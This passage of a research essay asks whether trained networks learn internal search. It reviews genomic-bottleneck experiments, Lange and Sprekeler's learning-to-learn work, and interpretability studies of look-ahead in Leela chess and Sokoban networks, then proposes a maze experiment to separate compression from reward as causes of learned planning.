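Several groups have built the bottleneck into artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues use two networks, a large one that does the task and a small "genomic" one that generates the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers train the large network on the task, train the genomic network to approximate the resulting weights, and then restart the large network from that approximation. For handwritten digits, they repeat this cycle 500 times.

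They then measured how well the large network did with its generated weights, before any further training:

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

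Guessing would score 10 percent on each task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the genomic network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost at its trained level after 492-fold compression and still played very well after about 3,500-fold compression.

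These ratios are far below the brain's 600,000, though larger networks may allow more compression. The labels' length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a small genomic network can in principle generate a very large one.

Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to keep the most generally useful information, but the results were mixed. A network generated to recognize digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked as well with the compressed weights as with the originals, although the compressed version passed on 92 times fewer parameters. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the original weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than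 starting from scratch.

Compression also didn't make networks better at learning their original task. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as any other network. This matters for the idea that a bottleneck leads to learning, because here the bottleneck produced innate skill and left the ability to learn unchanged.

Compression did change which skill the network acquired in one case. In a simulation where a two-legged "cheetah" earns reward for moving forward, ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. Networks generated with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than uncompressed ones. Compression acted as regularization and favored a movement that works in more conditions.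 The compression argument depends on this kind of effect, but here compression selected a better way of running, with no sign of search.

Lachi and colleagues add chance to the model. They sort neurons into cell types and store only an average and a spread for the connections between each pair of types, then draw the individual weights at random. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, but with 20 types in each layer the genome needs only 800 numbers. On images, this version did worse than the one without chance at mild compression and better at strong compression. In a simulated walking task, randomly drawn networks scored higher on average than the single network with every weight set to its average.

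The random draws also produced individuals with different strengths. Among 100 networks controlling a four-legged robot, skill on stairs did not correlate significantly with skill on rough ground. Such a population can cope with a change of terrain because some of its members already suit the new one. Selection favors those members, so no individual network has to compare alternatives.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bottleneck handles repeated computation, using a recurrent network built from a chain of identical modules. The network reads a stream of bits and must report whether the last *n* bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, for every *n* up to a limit that rises during training. Each time the limit rises, the researchers add a copy of the module. In one version, training sets the connections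 between neighboring modules directly. In the other, a small genomic network generates each connection from the positions of the two neurons it joins and the number of the module.

With 39 modules of 80 neurons, direct training has to adjust all 243,200 such connections, whereas the genomic network's size stays nearly constant as modules are added. The connections it generates are also similar across modules, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. The generated networks withstood random changes to these connections better, especially when the modules were small. A second memory task gave similar results.

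When a network spreads a search across its layers, gradient descent has to learn each copy of a repeated step separately. A genomic network can generate all the copies from one rule, so a long search could be nearly as short in the genome as in a programming language. The advantage applies equally to any other repetitive procedure, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The designers also supplied part of the repetition themselves by copying the modules.

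None of these three groups tested whether their networks plan. Recognizing digits, walking and remembering bits don't require planning. It might help in an arcade game, but Shuvaev and colleagues measured only the scores. Hamidi and colleagues left the study of their networks' inner workings to later research.

### From a bottleneck to learning

A brain can hold more useful information than its genome only if it takes the rest from its surroundings, so animals must learn any skill too large to inherit. But much of what they learn would fit in the genome. Zador gives the example of a fruit-eating animal that inherits a tendency to look for trees and has to learn where the local groves are. A rough map of the groves might take a few hundred bits, which the genome could easily hold, but the map would be wrong for relatives living elsewhere. The animal has to learn the map because the world varies,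 and a larger genome wouldn't help.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this effect without any genomic bottleneck. In their simplest task, an agent makes *T* choices between two levers, and *T* is its lifetime. One lever always pays nothing. The other pays an average of μ, which stays fixed during a lifetime but varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1. The agent can avoid this lever for life, or it can try it *n* times and then stay with whichever lever looks better. If it tries, its expected total is

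$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]$$

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the *n* tries. The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is what the agent earns later in those lifetimes where the uncertain lever looks worthwhile.

The simplest case is a lever whose payoff doesn't vary within a lifetime, so that one try reveals μ. The formula then gives the shortest lifetime in which trying it pays:

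| Standard deviation of μ between lifetimes | Shortest lifetime in which trying pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 choices |
| 1 | 14 choices |
| 0.5 | 237 choices |

When payoffs also vary from one try to the next, the agent needs more tries, which Lange and Sprekeler use as their measure of task complexity. So it may be better to inherit a fixed choice either because the same choice is right in nearly every lifetime, or because the right choice varies but takes too long to discover.

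Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on the task, and these mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Some learned to explore, and others learned to avoid the uncertain lever regardless of its reward. There were exceptions when they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, under conditions where learning was just barely the better strategy. Some of these networks explored, and some never touched the uncertain lever. When two strategies are nearly equally good, the starting point can determine which one training finds.

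Learning can also lead to innate behavior. In the *Baldwin effect*, individuals first survive because they can learn a behavior, and later generations are born with it. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) found in simulations that the ability to learn a behavior can make it several orders of magnitude more likely to become innate. Selection can thus replace a learning process with its result, much as Rohin Shah expected selection for speed to do.

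A genomic bottleneck is therefore not necessary for learning, because networks without one learned to learn when their tasks varied and their lifetimes were long enough. It is also not enough to produce learning, since networks with one acquired innate skills.

### From learning to planning

An animal can learn without planning, for instance by repeating whatever last brought food. Zador describes an inherited ability that comes closer to planning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain neurons begin to fire at particular places and so form a map. Rats inherit the tendency to form maps but learn each map's content. The map is a world model, which is one of the parts a search needs, but a rat could use it without searching, just to recognize where it is.

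Of these experiments, Lange and Sprekeler's second task produced the behavior most like planning. It again had no genomic bottleneck, and this time no weight decay. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid containing three invisible objects. The least valuable object is always in the same place, while the other two are in new places each lifetime. Reaching any object sends the agent back to the start. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the least valuable object every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes explored first, and once they had found the best object, they returned to it by a shorter route. When too little time remained to reach it, they went to the nearer object instead.

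Lange and Sprekeler call these "clear hallmarks of model-based behavior", but a small set of stored routes could produce the same behavior. The best object can be in 11 places and the second-best in five, which makes only 55 arrangements. A network could store a route for each, along with a rule for when time is running out. The researchers examined the network's internal activity, but not for signs that it compares routes.

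People clearly plan, but it is disputed how much of their success comes from planning. Vendrov attributes most of that success to culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argued in 2011 that social learning is essential for human adaptation. Culture also offers a way around the genomic bottleneck, because the design of a canoe can pass between people without going through the genome. The person who copies it doesn't have to compare designs.

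One reply is that culture depends on people who can do more than copy. Somebody has to adapt inherited methods to situations that no teacher foresaw, and people often do this alone and within minutes, as when they fit a shopping trip into a busy day. This shows that people can search, if only among a few options, which is enough to prove that selection can produce planners. But search may not explain their success, and if culture accounts for most of it, selection may have favored planning less strongly than human achievements suggest.

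### What evolution shows about gradient descent

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how a base optimizer can produce a mesa-optimizer. They call the example an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

The genomic bottleneck is one place where the analogy fails. Selection can shape a brain's wiring only through the genome, which is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a full description of that wiring. Zador points out that learning, unlike evolution, can change connections directly. Gradient descent also sets each weight directly, so what ordinary deep learning finds can stay in the weights without first passing through a similar bottleneck.

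Zador suggests that training a network does the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, so either the training program or the weights could correspond to the genome. Neither comparison puts gradient descent under the pressure that evolution faces. If the weights correspond to a brain's connections, the genome corresponds to the short program that sets up the network's architecture and training. Engineers write that program, and gradient descent doesn't change it. If the weights correspond to the genome, lifetime learning corresponds to what the network works out from its input as it runs. The weights are then a very large genome, with space for billions of bits of facts and heuristics.

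How much human planning reveals about trained networks therefore depends on why it evolved. If it evolved because genomes are small, it gives little reason to expect search from gradient descent. If it evolved because people kept meeting new situations and lived long enough to benefit from thinking them through, a network trained on sufficiently varied tasks could also learn to plan. Lange and Sprekeler's experiments support the second kind of explanation for learning, since variety and a long enough lifetime were sufficient for learning to evolve. A similar experiment on planning would vary the size of the genomic network and the variety of the tasks separately, then check whether the large network compares plans internally.

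## Whether chess and Sokoban networks search once tables are ruled out

Game-playing networks allow a more direct test of the compression argument than the human brain does, because researchers can read and edit every number inside them. Chess and the puzzle game Sokoban suit the argument well because a list of correct moves for either game is very long, while a short program can search for good ones. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

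### Networks smaller than their answer lists

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 530 million chess positions. The chess program Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train networks on 900,000 levels with four boxes each.

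The table compares how much these networks could store, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, with the length of a list of answers. The list gives the best of about 30 legal moves for each chess position, or one 30-step solution for each Sokoban level.

| Network | Parameters | Capacity (bits) | Answer list (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess transformer, largest | 270 million | 970 million | 2.6 billion |
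| Chess transformer, smallest | 9 million | 32 million | 2.6 billion |
| Sokoban, recurrent | 1.29 million | 4.6 million | 54 million |
| Sokoban, feedforward | 3.07 million | 11 million | 54 million |

None of these networks could store a plain list of the answers to its own training examples, let alone a full table for the game. Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of transformers, and the Sokoban networks have other designs, but the recurrent one couldn't store its list even if it used all 32 bits of every parameter.

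Results on new examples also count against memorization. The largest chess transformer solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of their starting positions appeared in its training data. The recurrent Sokoban network solved 99.3 percent of separate test levels. If search is the only short alternative to a lookup table, these networks should have learned to search.

### Look-ahead in chess

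The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without explicit search, although their program does search one move deep. It runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Engineers wrote that one-move search, so it doesn't show how the network arrives at each estimate. The researchers conclude that a transformer can hold an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method, but their tests measured only how well the network plays, and a large set of heuristics might produce similar estimates.

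*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a different network, the one that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. This transformer has 109 million parameters, so it can store about 390 million bits. The seven-piece endgame tables alone take up 375,000 times as much. Leela normally combines the network with a hand-written tree search, which the researchers switched off.

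They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't, since simple heuristics are less likely to be enough there. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Three kinds of experiment suggested that the network uses the third move when it chooses the first:

- **Replacing activations.** The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. The researchers replaced those for one square with the activations from a slightly altered position. When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move lands, the odds of the correct first move fell by an amount that would take a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. The most sensitive of the unrelated squares had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.
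- **Cutting a connection.** One component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, would take 50 percent down to 18 percent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading out the move.** A simple classifier trained on the activations identified the third move's square with 92 percent accuracy. On a network with random weights it managed 15 percent.

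This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but search also requires comparing alternatives. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, and the network often switched to the other. Cruz also found weak traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move ahead. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The important connection in the twelfth layer mattered much more in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in others.

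Later work shows that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favored the right move at some intermediate layer but then switched to a wrong one. It still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, although the effects were somewhat smaller. In 68 percent of cases, the network's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, while the solution was usually a forcing move. When the researchers edited the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

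The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two positions by these estimates would have played the correct move. At least in these puzzles, the network combines look-ahead with heuristics that sometimes override it, rather than searching and then returning the best-scoring candidate.

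### Plans in Sokoban

The recurrent Sokoban network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, runs them three times before each step and carries its memory to the next. It learned from rewards alone, with no planner or world model built in.

A simple classifier can read a plan from the network's activations. For each square, it predicts the direction in which a box will next leave. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, it correctly predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. To test whether the network uses this plan, the researchers edited the activations so that the classifier read a different direction. On hard levels, the agent then pushed the box that way about half the time. Bush, Chung and colleagues made similar edits to a separately trained network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement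 Learning* (2025). They used simple levels with a short route and a long one. Their most effective edits made the agent walk the long way in 99 percent of trials and push a box the long way in 81 percent.

The network also revises its plans. In examples from Bush and colleagues, it plans a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the direct route is blocked. Plans improve when the researchers hold the agent still for a few steps while the network keeps running. Six such *thinking steps* raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, which gives the network this extra time even though every step reduces the agent's reward. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of these early circles.

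*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, and each grid stands for one direction. A high number on a square of the "right" grid means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. Small filters extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, and the same filters carry these back along the path, erasing it. If two routes leave the same square, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

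The network thus generates candidate routes, rejects some of them and settles on one. Whether it also scores them is less clear. The 2025 study argues that the stored numbers work much like estimates of value, and that the network is a mesa-optimizer. But these numbers don't reflect the length of a route, although longer routes earn less reward. A shorter route usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The 2024 study, which shares several authors, concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. It found no sign that the network represents the values of competing plans.

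This is search under a loose reading of the definition, with the network crudely scoring whether a route reaches a target without hitting an obstacle. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents its objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer.

### Weight sharing, size and regularization

If a preference for short descriptions produced these mechanisms, they should be more common where search takes fewer weights. It takes fewer in the recurrent Sokoban network because each filter between two grids has nine weights, which the network reuses on every square and in every pass. *Searching for Search* predicts that networks that can't reuse weights from layer to layer will be less likely to search.

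But plans also appear in networks without recurrence. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues compared three designs. They used the F1 score to measure how well a classifier could read the plan. This score combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are right with the share of actual moves it finds.

| Network | Parameters | Reuses layers | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three layers run three times | 1.29 million | within and between steps | 86% |
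| Recurrent, one layer run once | 0.99 million | between steps only | 72% |
| Feedforward | 3.07 million | no | 85% |

The feedforward network's plan was almost as easy to read as that of the larger recurrent network, but it solved only 59 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 percent for the recurrent one. This comparison is not a controlled test of weight sharing, because the three networks also differ in size, depth and memory, and the researchers did not test all the classifiers on the same levels. The classifiers' scores also measure how readable a plan is, not how many alternatives the network compared. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a feedforward network, and left the role of architecture to future work.

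Leela's network is also feedforward, yet it looks ahead. It applies the same weights to all 64 squares, which may partly avoid the need for separate weights for each step of an unrolled loop. Cruz found that the component linking the third move to the first also matters for the fifth and seventh moves, so one set of weights may handle several future moves in parallel.

None of these studies tested whether search becomes more common as the number of parameters falls. Ruoss and colleagues varied network size, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.9 percent with 9 million parameters to 95.4 percent with 270 million, but they didn't examine how each network chose its moves. None of the studies varied regularization either. The 2024 Sokoban study used such a small penalty on weights that its authors believe it had "essentially no effect". Plans can therefore form without a strong explicit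 penalty, though the network's limited size or a bias in gradient descent could still have favored short solutions.

### Two reasons to learn search

Even a clear case of search in these networks wouldn't show that compression produced it, because search also improves play, and training for reward would favor it even if description length didn't matter. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, adding a tree search to Leela's network raised its rating from 2292 to 2858. The recurrent Sokoban network solved 58 percent fewer levels when the contents of the grids that hold its plan were erased.

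A simple model, similar to the formula Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their urn experiments, separates the two influences. Suppose that the odds of learning search rather than some alternative are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{alternative})} = a\,\Delta R + b\,\Delta L$$

Here Δ*R* is how much more reward search earns, and Δ*L* is how many fewer bits search takes to write in weights. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly training responds to each. The compression argument is about *b*Δ*L*. If *a*Δ*R* is 10, the odds in favor of search are about 22,000 to 1 even when *b* is zero. Finding search in a game where it earns more reward therefore gives almost no evidence about *b*.

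The timing of learning also doesn't show whether planning came from pressure for short descriptions or from selection for reward. Bush and colleagues found that readable plans appeared during training along with the ability to benefit from extra thinking steps. Selection for reward would produce the same pattern, since a plan that improves with more computation also helps the agent solve levels.

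A third possible cause in chess is that the networks were trained to reproduce the results of search. Leela's network learned to predict the moves favored by a tree search, and the transformers learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. The Sokoban networks had no such examples to copy, so they are better evidence that gradient descent can find something like search by itself, and that such a procedure fits into 1.29 million parameters. The compression argument depends on both points, but neither shows that training prefers search because it is short.

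### An experiment to separate the causes

To isolate the effect of compression, researchers need a task where a policy that doesn't search can earn as much reward as one that does. A fixed set of mazes would work. The network would receive a maze as input and earn full reward only for a shortest route. The mazes should contain loops, so that following a wall isn't enough. During training, the network could earn full reward either by recognizing each maze and recalling its route or by working out the route each time.

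Researchers would train two kinds of network with the same number of layer applications. One would reuse a single block of weights for every round of computation, and the other would have separate weights for each round. By the earlier maze estimates, a stored route takes about 200 bits. A path-finder takes about 4,000 bits if the network can repeat one step in a loop, and about 300,000 if it has to store 100 copies of that step. Search should then become the shorter solution at about 20 mazes in the first kind of network and about 1,500 in the second. A network with a million parameters could memorize some 18,000 routes, so neither kind would reach its capacity at these thresholds. The thresholds are rough, but the gap between them should be large.

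| Change | If short descriptions drive search | If reward alone drives search |
|---|---|---|
| More mazes, with room to memorize them all | search becomes more common | no change |
| Reusing weights between rounds | search appears with fewer mazes | no change |
| A stronger penalty on description length, with equal reward | search becomes more common | no change |
| Extra reward that only search can earn, with the lengths unchanged | no change | search becomes more common |

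Both causes may operate at once. All four changes would then have an effect, and researchers could estimate *a* and *b* from the sizes of those effects.

Reusing weights may also make search easier to learn, which would look like a preference for short descriptions. To check, researchers could start some networks with a working path-finder and others with memorized routes, then continue training both. Varma and colleagues did something similar with networks that had already learned modular arithmetic. If networks abandon the path-finder when there are few mazes, it can't be because the path-finder was hard to learn. Each condition would need many random starting points, because Lange and Sprekeler found that the starting point can decide the outcome when two strategies are nearly equally good.

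Success on new mazes would show that a network no longer depends on stored routes, but not that it searches, since it might have learned a direct rule. To show search, the researchers would also have to examine its internal activations. They could find two routes that the network represents at once, weaken one by editing the activations, and check whether the network switches to the other. They would also need to show that the choice depends on how the routes score, which remains uncertain for the Sokoban network.
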